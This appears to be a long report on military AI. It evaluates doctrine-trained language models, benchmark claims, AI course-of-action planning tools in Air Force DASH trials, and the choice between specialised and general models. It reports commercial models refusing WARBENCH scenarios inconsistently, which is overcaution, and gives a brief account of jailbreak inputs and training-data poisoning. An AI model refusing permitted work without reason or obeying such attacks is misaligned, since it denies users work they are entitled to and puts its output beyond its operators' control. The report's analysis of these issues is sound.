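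Such checks are useful even when a model seems to know its doctrine. Ruiz and Sell show TRACLM's third version listing the eight principles of sustainment, and credit it with perfect recall. But the model's list includes "awareness" where the Army's 2019 sustainment manual, ADP 4-0, has "integration". The other seven are right, and a reader without the manual would have no reason to doubt the list.

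Retrieval also gives a model information about events after its training ended. One Salute-Bench question asks why Secretary Hegseth thinks a "blemish-free record" harms military effectiveness. Qwen3-8B answered that Lloyd Austin was the secretary of defense and suggested that the question named the wrong person. Salute-LLM, which had trained on recent defence news, answered correctly, but its training data will also go out of date.

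Park and colleagues compared retrieval with training. Retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice score from 77.3% to 80.9%, compared with 86.0% for Salute-LLM. On open-ended questions, retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's score from 55.2 to 60.4, compared with 64.5 for Salute-LLM. Retrieval also increased the time per question from 0.37 to 3.94 seconds. They concluded that retrieval doesn't fully replace training.

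That conclusion holds for their set-up, which put retrieval at an unusual disadvantage. To keep the comparison fair, they removed from the index the passages they had used to make the test questions, because Salute-LLM had not trained on those passages either. But an officer who looks something up would normally have the right manual in the index, and retrieval is mainly meant to find the relevant page. The experiment shows that training helps more than retrieval when the exact answer isn't in the index, but it doesn't show which method is better when the answer is there.

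Retrieval and training on military material also work together, because a model trained on terms such as Class V is more likely to make sense of retrieved passages that use them. EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for laptops and other local devices, combines a military-trained model with retrieval and links to the sources. Park and colleagues did not test Salute-LLM with retrieval, so their results don't show how far the gains from the two methods add up.

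### Comparison with larger models

On multiple-choice questions, Salute-LLM outscored Qwen3-30B, which has several times as many parameters and scored 78.1%. Qwen3-30B had generated the questions with access to the source passages, but it often could not answer them without that access. On this test, military training therefore helped a small model more than extra size did.

GPT-5 answered 92.2% of the questions correctly and Salute-LLM 86.0%, so the small model made nearly twice as many errors. The researchers gave GPT-5 no special military training and don't know of any it had. On open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored 72.3 and Salute-LLM 64.5.

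GPT-5 helped select the test questions, though. Language models write many bad exam questions. Rousseau and colleagues quote one about "the message" connected with General Leclerc's aircraft, with no explanation of which message. Park and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 rate each candidate for validity and difficulty, which cut 8,139 multiple-choice questions to 973. GPT-5 was given the source passage, but it presumably rejected some questions because it disagreed with the answer key. It might have got those questions wrong in the test, so the filter probably raised its score, though nobody has measured by how much.

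Five practitioners from a defence company then audited 400 questions and passed all of them. The pass mark was lenient, because an auditor could accept a question that failed one criterion, even the one on factual errors. Pass rates on the individual criteria ranged from 87% to 97%. The grades for open-ended answers have somewhat better support. Two people with defence experience graded 100 answers each from Salute-LLM, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-8B, but none from GPT-5. They ranked the three models in the same order as the grading model did.

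### EdgeRunner's claim of parity with GPT-5

In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI describe fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They did no further pretraining, only instruction training on 1.6 million question-answer records. One language model summarised each document, another used the summary and a passage to write the pairs, and another approved, repaired or discarded them.

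The company then compared its model with GPT-5 on four military test sets. Both models have adjustable reasoning effort, so the company tested each at low, medium and high. In the table, a win means that EdgeRunner 20B did better than GPT-5 at the same setting, with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the models were equally good.

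| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combat arms | 180 | tie | tie | win |
| Combat medic | 446 | tie | tie | loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | tie | tie | tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | loss | win | win |

FitzGerald and colleagues summarise this as EdgeRunner 20B matching or exceeding GPT-5 in all but two cases. But seven of the twelve results are ties, which only means that the test found no difference. At medium effort, the ties include the cyber questions, where EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, the medic questions, where it made 32% more, and the combat arms questions, where it made 27% fewer. Tests this coarse cannot show that the models perform equally, and they may miss an advantage for either one.

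The company keeps the actual scores secret and publishes only errors relative to GPT-5's. The standard errors give away a little more. Let $e$ be GPT-5's error rate at medium effort, $n$ the number of questions and $r$ the standard error as a fraction of $e$. Each answer earns between 0 and 1, so the variance of the scores can't exceed $e(1-e)$. If the company calculated its standard errors in the usual way, then

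$$r^2 \le \frac{1-e}{e\,n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \le \frac{1}{1+n r^2}$$

For the cyber set, $n$ is 142 and $r$ is 0.41, so GPT-5 lost at most about 4% of the marks, equivalent to six questions. EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors, or about two more wrong answers. The set is too small and too easy to separate two good models. It is also the only one of the four sets that a human expert wrote without help from AI.

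The 5,000-question set gives much firmer results. EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5 at low effort but 5.4% fewer at medium effort, with a similar lead at high effort. The same calculation puts GPT-5's error rate on this set at no more than 40%, so the medium-effort difference is at most about 2 percentage points. With twelve comparisons, one or two might fall below the 0.05 threshold by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by twelve, to about 0.004. Three results meet the stricter threshold: EdgeRunner 20B's loss on the medic questions, its loss at low effort on the 5,000-question set, and its win at medium effort on that set. Its high-effort win on the same set narrowly misses, with a p-value of 0.005.

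A rough match with GPT-5 on the large set is therefore statistically believable, but the set may not be fair. EdgeRunner AI produced it with an adapted version of the software that produced its training data. The company used different prompts, had three Army officers check the results, and deleted questions that closely matched training records, but these steps don't remove the style that the test answers share with the training data. The published sample answer is a long text with numbered headings and bold type, as is typical of language models. A model trained on 1.6 million answers from a similar source may more easily produce what the answer key contains. Unlike Park and colleagues, who kept their test passages out of training, FitzGerald and colleagues don't report doing so with the test's source documents.

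A language model graded all the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The company does not report checking these grades against human ones. The company withholds the questions for national security reasons, but US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them.

On the military tests, FitzGerald and colleagues compare their model with GPT-5 but not with gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so the published results also don't show what the military training achieved. gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, might already have been close to GPT-5 on these questions. The results do show that fine-tuning did little harm on general tests, where only one of 18 comparisons with gpt-oss-20b, in school mathematics at low effort, was significantly worse. Reaching this result took more than 40 full training runs, and the size of the training steps was critical. In one pair of runs, making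 the steps ten times as large raised errors on the 5,000-question set from 13% above the final model's to 128% above.

### Why the two studies disagree

Salute-LLM clearly trails GPT-5, while EdgeRunner 20B roughly matches it. This may be partly because EdgeRunner 20B is better. It started from a larger model that reasons before answering, and it was trained on six times as many military records.

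The tests differ at least as much as the models do. GPT-5 helped select the questions in Salute-Bench, and EdgeRunner AI wrote or commissioned all of its own questions. Each choice probably favours the model that scored well on that test.

The two teams also set different standards of proof. GPT-5's 6-point lead over Salute-LLM on 973 questions is far larger than chance would explain. If the same two percentages had come from a set the size of the cyber set (142 questions) or the combat arms set (180), the difference would not have been statistically significant, and Salute-LLM would also have achieved parity by EdgeRunner AI's standard.

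Running both models on the same test would settle much of this, but no suitable test is open to everyone. The Army center has good reason to keep MilBench closed, because a model could otherwise be trained on the questions, making its score meaningless. JointStaffBench, which tests knowledge of US joint doctrine, is limited to government and allied personnel. As a result, each developer has built a new test and announced its own model's score. An independent body could keep the questions secret and still produce comparable scores by holding a closed test and running every developer's model on it.

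Both studies also use GPT-5, released in August 2025, as their point of comparison. Even if a small military model clearly matched GPT-5, that would not show that it performs as well as the general models of late 2026.

### Knowledge tests and use under pressure

A knowledge question usually contains everything needed to answer it, has one right answer, and often points to the relevant rule. EdgeRunner's sample medic question gives the number of the Army manual on field sanitation. A medic in the field has to notice without that hint that sanitation is the problem before knowledge of the manual helps. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adds that military planning rarely has a single correct answer, so standard benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model plans.

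*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of planning more than of knowledge, tested nine general models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The models that named fewer of the legal limits in a scenario also broke more of them. The researchers infer that most violations came from failing to notice that a rule applied. This is plausible, though the pattern could also arise because the stronger models were better overall. A question that names the rule cannot detect whether a model would have noticed that it applied.

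Knowledge scores may also not reflect the effects of compression, in which developers store a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it fits on a small device. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to 4, the share of its recommendations that complied with the law fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. EdgeRunner 20B also runs in a 4-bit format, but it is much larger, and OpenAI designed the original model for that format, so it may not be affected in the same way. FitzGerald and colleagues tested the compressed version, but only on questions and answers. Li and colleagues' figures are best read as a warning about small models, because their study included no military-trained model and the three models that graded the answers were among the nine tested.

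Some newer tests cover rules instead of general doctrine. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found serious gaps. They also recorded refusals, which ordinary knowledge tests tend to overlook even though a model can know an answer and decline to give it. In the WARBENCH scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%. The refusals followed no military logic. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused equally violent ones set in the former Soviet Union. FitzGerald and colleagues say they are preparing refusal tests for their own models. Park and colleagues plan to release their model for research only and do not intend it for real operations.

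## Software that proposes plans

Testers can score a detector by comparing its output with labels that people have already given the images. A new plan has no correct answer to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the plan must achieve, which limits it must respect and whether it would work.

### A small mission

Suppose a navy ship has lost power and is drifting near a hostile coast. The commander's intent, a short statement of what the mission must achieve, is to keep a patrol aircraft over the ship from minute 60 until a tug arrives at minute 300, while minimizing risk to aircrews. Aircraft A is 40 minutes away and has usable fuel for 240 minutes. Aircraft B is 90 minutes away and has usable fuel for 360. A tanker could give A fuel for another 120 minutes, but it would have to fly within range of coastal missiles.

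Planning software takes in these facts, assembles candidate plans and checks each one. If an aircraft is $d$ minutes away and has fuel for $e$ minutes, it can spend $s$ minutes over the ship only if

$$2d + s \le e$$

| Plan | Time over the ship | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | Minutes 60 to 220 | Fails: 80 minutes without cover |
| B alone | Minutes 90 to 270 | Fails: arrives late and leaves early |
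| A, then B | Minutes 60 to 300 | Passes |
| A with the tanker | Minutes 60 to 300 | Passes, with more risk |

The officer would typically see only the two plans that passed, drawn as routes on a map with a timeline, fuel margins and a risk rating.

### Solvers and language models

In optimisation, programmers write the limits as formulas and a program called a solver searches for the best plan that meets them all. Let $z_k$ be 1 if a plan uses aircraft $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r_k$ be the risk to that aircraft's crew. The solver looks for the plan with the smallest total risk,

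$$\sum_k r_k z_k$$

among those that satisfy the fuel limit and keep an aircraft over the ship throughout. Large problems have too many combinations to list. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair 20 aircraft with 20 tasks. A solver therefore builds plans piece by piece, and abandons a partial plan as soon as it breaks a limit or can no longer beat the best plan found so far. If the search finishes, the result is either the best plan under the formulas or a proof that no plan exists.

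That guarantee covers only what someone wrote into the formulas. If they also reward saving fuel, the solver will have B arrive at the exact minute A leaves, and any delay will leave the ship uncovered. A human planner would send B early, since it has 100 minutes of fuel to spare. If A carries an infrared camera and the ship is under cloud, the plan fails unless a programmer accounted for cloud.

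A language model can work from the commander's paragraph without anyone turning it into formulas. It may also raise points nobody listed, such as whether the ship's crew needs a doctor. But nothing in the way it produces text enforces the fuel limit. It might write that A can stay for four hours because it has four hours of fuel, without counting the flight there and back. Current models would rarely get such a small problem wrong, but a plan for 50 aircraft can read just as smoothly when its arithmetic is wrong.

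Developers can combine the two methods. The language model turns the briefing into formulas and sends them to a solver. The solver returns either a plan or the limits that conflict, and the model then revises its draft. This removes most arithmetic errors but not translation errors. If the model leaves out the cloud cover, the solver will accept a plan that depends on seeing through it. An officer can catch this by reading the list of limits, which is usually much shorter than the list of plans.

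### COA-GPT and Smack Technologies

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system that used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, to draft plans. Goecks and Waytowich built it at the US Army's research laboratory. The prompt contained excerpts from doctrine, the objective, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every unit. The model returned one or more named plans, each with a short rationale and one command for every friendly unit. The software drew the commands as arrows on a map, and an officer could type corrections to get a new draft. The prompt required an explanation of why each plan was feasible with the resources available, but the unit data didn't include fuel or ammunition levels, and no solver checked the explanation. The software simulated a plan only after the officer had approved it.

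The test was a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units, most of them in fixed positions. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or sent back over a bridge. With text input alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to favor high-scoring actions. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds without the practice that the leading reinforcement-learning program had needed, which was 112,000 simulated battles.

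COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, possibly because it gave its units a single order for the whole battle while the others issued new commands throughout. The scores come from only five plans per version. The researchers ran each plan ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the repeats add little information. The human feedback was the same two scripted corrections each time. One was to split the force and advance on both enemy artillery units, so part of the gain from feedback came from the researchers' own tactics.

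Smack Technologies, a US start-up, says it applies reinforcement learning to military planning. It says its model works through war games, experts score the model's plans, and training makes highly rated plans more likely. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quotes its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, as saying that no training set exists for World War Three and that the knowledge needed isn't in doctrinal manuals. Markoff also says that models like Claude can't do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large operation requires. This objection is weaker when a general model can pass those calculations to a solver.

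Expert scoring would probably be hard to scale. No panel of officers could score 112,000 battles, so the company would need either a method that learns from far fewer examples or a program that imitates the experts' scores. In the second case, the planning model would also learn the program's mistakes. The article includes no test results.

### The first two DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planners in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Industry software teams and one Air Force team build prototype tools alongside battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Each of the first three trials covered one step of planning: deciding which actions are possible and permitted, matching a weapon or other capability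 to the action, and building a full course of action around that match.

In DASH-1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. An Air Force press release, Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), reports that average decision time fell to one-seventh. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans alone, with a similar error rate. The unaided scenario always came first, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

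DASH-2, held in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the trials, was more cautious, telling reporters that a tool produced ten options in about eight seconds while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the tool's options were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example, a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that the errors were subtle,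 which makes them harder for a reviewer to catch.

Both accounts can be true, because a tool that is "about as accurate as people" will still often produce flawed plans if people do. According to the release, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. That is encouraging for the developers, but it also means that one fault made more than a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid. Several human planners working separately would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

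The speed figures depend heavily on what the Air Force counted. DefenseScoop quoted an official statement that the machines were 16 times faster, while Breaking Defense calculated from the general's numbers that they were 400 times faster per option.

### DASH-3

DASH-3 took place in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British participants, six company teams and the Air Force's own developers. The participants had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship, moving aircraft whose home base was damaged, and investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal. The tools had to account for risk, fuel, timing, routes and supporting forces.

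Some press accounts swap the two machine figures from this trial. The Air Force's own release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives them as follows:

| | Speed | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human teams | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Machines | Up to 90% faster | 97% for the best tool |

The release also says the tools produced plans in under a minute. That would be about 95% faster than 19 minutes, so the Air Force probably didn't measure all the times the same way.

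The table compares the best tool with typical human performance. The Air Force published no viability figures for the other tools or for the best human team. It evaluated the plans itself, and the release omits the number of plans, the criteria, and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyberspace. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The organisers then deliberately put the participants under stress,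 and many forgot or misremembered what they had read. The software retained all of it. However, the company behind the best tool had first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use, work that the comparison of planning times does not include.

The result still has some value, because a staff in a major war would face unfamiliar problems under stress, and remembering every page of a briefing is an advantage. But the 48% isn't a good estimate of how often experienced planners fail at work they know.

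The release also gives no viability figure for plans that a person had reviewed and corrected, although the Air Force intends people to use the tools that way. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a good foundation. A plan could therefore count as viable and still need work. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

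The published figures can't show how much the software itself improved between DASH-2 and DASH-3, partly because the tasks differed. Weather may also explain some of the apparent improvement. Cloud made the plan in General Claude's example unworkable, but the DASH-3 simulation didn't fully include weather. Staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the tools may have had fewer chances to repeat that kind of error. Developers in DASH-2 also had only two weeks, too little time to build in checks, and many of the companies returned for DASH-3 with that experience. In addition, the general was talking about machine plans as a whole, while the 97% figure is for a single tool.

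### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three steps, so that each tool's output fed the next. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, with the software, the team completed five or six in that time. The team had also had a week of practice by then. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the data analysis was still under way.

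Errors can accumulate when one tool's output feeds the next. If three chained tools were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent and nobody caught them, the final plan would be right about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). Reviewing each stage would help, but it would use up some of the time the tools save.

Another trial followed in July 2026, with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario and problems that had no perfect answer. These conditions are closer to real planning, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability. Viability would also be a less useful measure here, because several workable plans may put different things at risk.

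### Two benchmarks for planning

Benchmarks avoid some of the problems with DASH because every model gets the same material and the researchers publish their scoring method. In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues put each model in command of one side in an anonymised historical engagement and asked it for a new course of action. Three language models scored each plan using checklists written by experts in military law. A plan could earn up to 3 points each for its choice of targets and its allocation of forces, and up to 2 each for timing and for protecting friendly forces. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

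Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 0.84, while small models running on a laptop scored about 0.2. All the models did worse in cities than in open country, and when one side was much stronger. Opus scored 0.95 when the forces were fairly even and 0.76 when one side was more than three times as strong. It complied with the law of war in 92% of decisions where a legal limit applied, compared with 31% to 38.5% for the small models. Across all models, disproportionate force made up 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites 27%.

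Planners rarely have complete information, so Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted information in the scenarios. Opus's score fell to 0.74 when they deleted 40% of the sentences and to 0.52 when they deleted 60%. Replacing 40% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports lowered it to 0.48. The models tended to rely on whatever numbers remained, such as troop counts, or to follow one report and ignore the one that contradicted it. They did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification.

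Some of this decline is unavoidable, since no planner can choose a target that the scenario no longer mentions. Li and colleagues report no scores for human officers, so it's unclear whether people would do better. The plan scores measure agreement with a checklist, and nobody simulated the plans to see whether they would succeed. In a check on 27 scenarios, language-model judges agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them, but that check covered legal violations, not tactics.

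Five of the models could also reason at length before answering. Doing so raised legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average and plan quality by only 0.02. Li and colleagues found that the models were more likely to write out legal considerations when they reasoned first. They therefore suggest an easy safeguard, which is to tell a model to list three legal limits before it recommends anything.

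*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find and combine the facts that a plan depends on, which is an earlier part of the work. Experts wrote more than 100 questions about one training operation, with 50 maps, and the researchers used 60 of the questions. A model had to find the right files, read the orders, search spreadsheets and open maps. GPT-4o answered 35 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 13.

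These scores are a poor guide to planning ability. To limit costs, the researchers allowed ten steps per question, and models that described their intentions at length often used them all before answering. GPT-4o got 15 of the 20 hardest questions right but only 8 of the 20 easiest, apparently because models often tried to answer the easy ones without opening the files. That doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that models struggle most with the harder questions. All four models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

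The benchmark's most useful feature is a category of unsolvable tasks, in which the documents show that the mission can't succeed and the right answer is to say so. A solver can prove that no plan meets its constraints, but a language model asked for a plan may write one anyway. Palnitkar and colleagues don't report separate scores for these tasks.

### What is left for the officer

In DASH-2, a single tool generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours for a single problem. The tools therefore ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent, and the ranking determines which ones anyone reads. An officer who reads only the top three is in effect relying on the software to rule out the rest. Many of the options may also be small variations on one idea. COA-GPT's prompt required each plan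 to differ significantly from the others, which is a sensible rule for any such tool.

Choosing between two sound plans is the part of planning that most clearly belongs to a person. In the drifting-ship example, sending B ties up a second patrol aircraft, while sending the tanker exposes its crew to missiles. Software can display both drawbacks, but the commander has to decide which matters more.

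Checking a plan takes time and expertise. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told a panel that narrow uses help because operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. DASH-3 deliberately gave people unfamiliar work. The best tool had a large advantage over them, but they were also poorly placed to spot a subtle error in its plans.

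A missing option is even harder to notice. Suppose a destroyer near the drifting ship has a helicopter that could cover the last 80 minutes, leaving B free for other work. If nobody entered the destroyer in the system, neither plan will include it, and checking the two plans more carefully won't reveal it. An officer who has only read finished plans may be less likely to think of the destroyer than one who has spent 19 minutes with the map. That officer may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias.

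Sketching an option before looking at the software's could help, as could having the software list the forces and limits it used. The published DASH results can't show whether either would work, because they are counts of viable plans, and a list of viable plans can still omit the best one.

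## Choosing between a specialised and a general model

An armed force that needs software for a job can commission a model for that job, train an existing model further on its own material, or buy access to a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. The most accurate option depends on the task. A detector with the right training images still beats a general model at locating objects in overhead pictures, but GPT-5 answered more doctrine questions correctly than Salute-LLM, a small model trained on doctrine. Practical differences often matter as much as accuracy, and they don't all favour the same kind of model.

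### Range of tasks and ease of testing

The data scientist Drew Breunig, interviewed in 2024 for Defense One's *Is 'Big AI' beating 'small AI'*, contrasts AI "interns" with AI "cogs". An intern helps an expert with tedious work, and the expert catches its mistakes. A cog does one job inside a larger system without supervision, so it has to be right nearly every time. A military example is software that reads the instrument indicators in a helicopter cockpit.

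A general model is a useful assistant because it can attempt requests that nobody foresaw. If a patrol finds a document in an unexpected language, an officer can ask for a translation, then a summary, then a comparison with last week's reports, without commissioning a separate program for each task. But the model is hard to test because nobody can list all such requests in advance.

Some arithmetic shows how much harder. Suppose testers run a system on $n$ cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

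$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model handles 3,000 test cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided the cases resemble those in real use. For the cockpit reader, testers can photograph the instruments in every light and position. A general model that does 50 kinds of staff work would need 3,000 cases for each, or 150,000 in all, and the staff would soon find another use that hadn't been tested. Someone would also have to judge each written answer. A developer can avoid much of this work by restricting a general model to one task and a fixed set of answers, but then the buyer loses the flexibility.

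### Operation without a network

Drones, ships and forward units often lose contact with data centres because of jamming or distance, so any model they rely on has to fit on a local device. A model with $N$ parameters, stored at $b$ bits each, needs

$$\frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

for its weights, which is another name for its parameters. Twenty billion parameters at 4 bits each make 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes.

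| Model | Parameters | Bits each | Memory for weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkySeaLand's satellite-image detector | 1.22 million | 32 | 4.9 megabytes |
| An 8-billion-parameter model such as Salute-LLM, uncompressed | 8 billion | 16 | 16 gigabytes |
| A 20-billion-parameter model such as EdgeRunner 20B | 20 billion | 4 | 10 gigabytes |
| An invented large model | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 gigabytes |

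The detector would fit on almost any drone. The 20-billion-parameter model needs a good laptop, and the largest one needs a rack of specialised processors.

A language model also needs memory for the text it is working on, because it stores intermediate values for every token. Llama-3-8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, at two bytes per number, which comes to about 130 kilobytes per token. A text of 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, therefore takes another gigabyte.

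Speed is a further limit. To write each token, the processor has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. On a laptop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, a 10-gigabyte model that uses all its parameters for every token can write at most 10 tokens a second. gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model behind EdgeRunner 20B, uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, or 1.8 gigabytes, so it can write at most about 55 tokens a second.

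Sherman Williams, whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" on a poor front-line network beats GPT-5 in an unreachable data centre. That is true for a unit that has lost its link, but the 85% is an investor's illustration, not a measurement, and the argument is much weaker for a headquarters with a good connection. Even so, a reachable data centre can become a target, as when Iran targeted an Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain.

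OpenAI presents the need for a connection as a safeguard. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company supplies models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, because on edge devices they could be used in autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI also runs its own safety software there, including classifiers it can update, to check that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security lead, argued that autonomous systems need a model on the device, and that a cloud-only contract therefore keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons and sensors.

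Cloud-only deployment is a partial safeguard. A drone with a working link could still send pictures to a data centre and act on the reply, though delay and jamming would make this unreliable. A model in the cloud can also help to choose targets that a separate weapon then attacks. The safeguard does not cover models that OpenAI lets anyone download, such as gpt-oss-20b, which EdgeRunner AI has already adapted for laptops.

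### Secrecy of data

A question typed into a public chatbot leaves the user's network, and the question alone can reveal a plan. But a general model doesn't have to expose secrets to its developer, because the supplier can install a copy on a classified network. Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

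Training on secret material creates a different problem, which affects specialised models more. A model retains traces of its training text, and users can sometimes recover passages just by asking it questions. If an army fine-tunes a model on reports from ten secret programmes, it should restrict the model to people with clearance for all ten. Retrieval avoids this, because the software can check a user's clearance before it passes a document to the model. For material that only some users may see, an army should generally prefer retrieval to training, whichever kind of model it uses.

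### The argument for separate military models

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker make the best-known case against using commercial general models in war. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They use "foundation models" for general-purpose models that produce text, images or audio.

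Their argument starts with the personal data about civilians that developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers to train commercial models. The same data helps intelligence services identify and follow people, so a model trained on it could help any armed force with access to the model, including an enemy's. Developers can't simply delete the data from the model later, because some methods for making a model forget a record let attackers reconstruct that record.

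Security is the next concern. Attackers can craft inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions or give wrong answers, and an input that works on one model often works on others. They can also tamper with training by planting misleading examples on web pages they control that developers collect, or by deliberately rewarding bad answers when hired to rate a model's output.

Engineers of military and safety-critical systems normally guard against tampering by documenting where every component came from, a practice called traceability. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that developers of commercial models can't provide traceability for web-scale data and a large, scattered workforce. They conclude that armed forces may need to keep military models separate from commercial ones.

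Traceability is the most convincing argument for a narrow model. An army can record who took and labelled each picture in a detector's training set, even if there are millions, but nobody can do the same for most of the text on the web. A narrow model also accepts fewer kinds of input, so there are fewer ways to attack it, although decoys can still fool it.

The argument about personal data supports separation less strongly. Its main examples of harm are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. The examples show the danger of choosing targets from personal data and error-prone predictions, which purpose-built military systems can also do. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that military-only models would still make errors and leak training data. They don't measure how often attacks succeed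 against each kind of model, so the size of the security gain is unknown.

In *GeoScope*, a general model counted objects in unfamiliar image collections better than detectors that had not trained on those collections. Results like this have undermined the earlier claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data.

### Cost of keeping up to date

The owner of a specialised model pays for each update. When a new vehicle appears, someone has to collect and label pictures of it, then retrain and retest the detector. Computing is often a small part of the bill. Training Salute-LLM took about three days on two or three processors, which is at most 216 processor-hours, or about $650 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Preparing the documents, questions and tests probably cost far more. Pete Warden, who heads a start-up that puts small models on devices, told Defense One in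 2024 that models for jobs such as tracking drones were already good enough, but that developers lacked data that reflected real use. Warden sells such systems, but the TNO results on camouflaged vehicles support his point about data.

The supplier of a general model spreads its training costs over all its customers, who receive improvements without having to commission them. These improvements can quickly erase a specialised model's lead, as they did for TRACLM on the Army's exam and for the specialist detector on everyday photographs of crowded scenes.

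Some researchers expected this progress to slow. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argued in 2024 that larger models brought shrinking gains while using rapidly growing amounts of energy and computing power. General models have improved enormously since then, so the argument is a poor guide to what they can do, but its point about energy still matters at a remote base that runs on generators.

Updates to general models create work for the user, too. A deployed copy of Claude does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The new model may be better overall but still fail at something the old one did well. An office that uses it for 50 jobs should therefore recheck all 50, or at least those where an error would do serious harm.

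### Dependence on a supplier

A supplier can raise its price, go out of business or object to how a customer uses its product. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest public case of such an objection.

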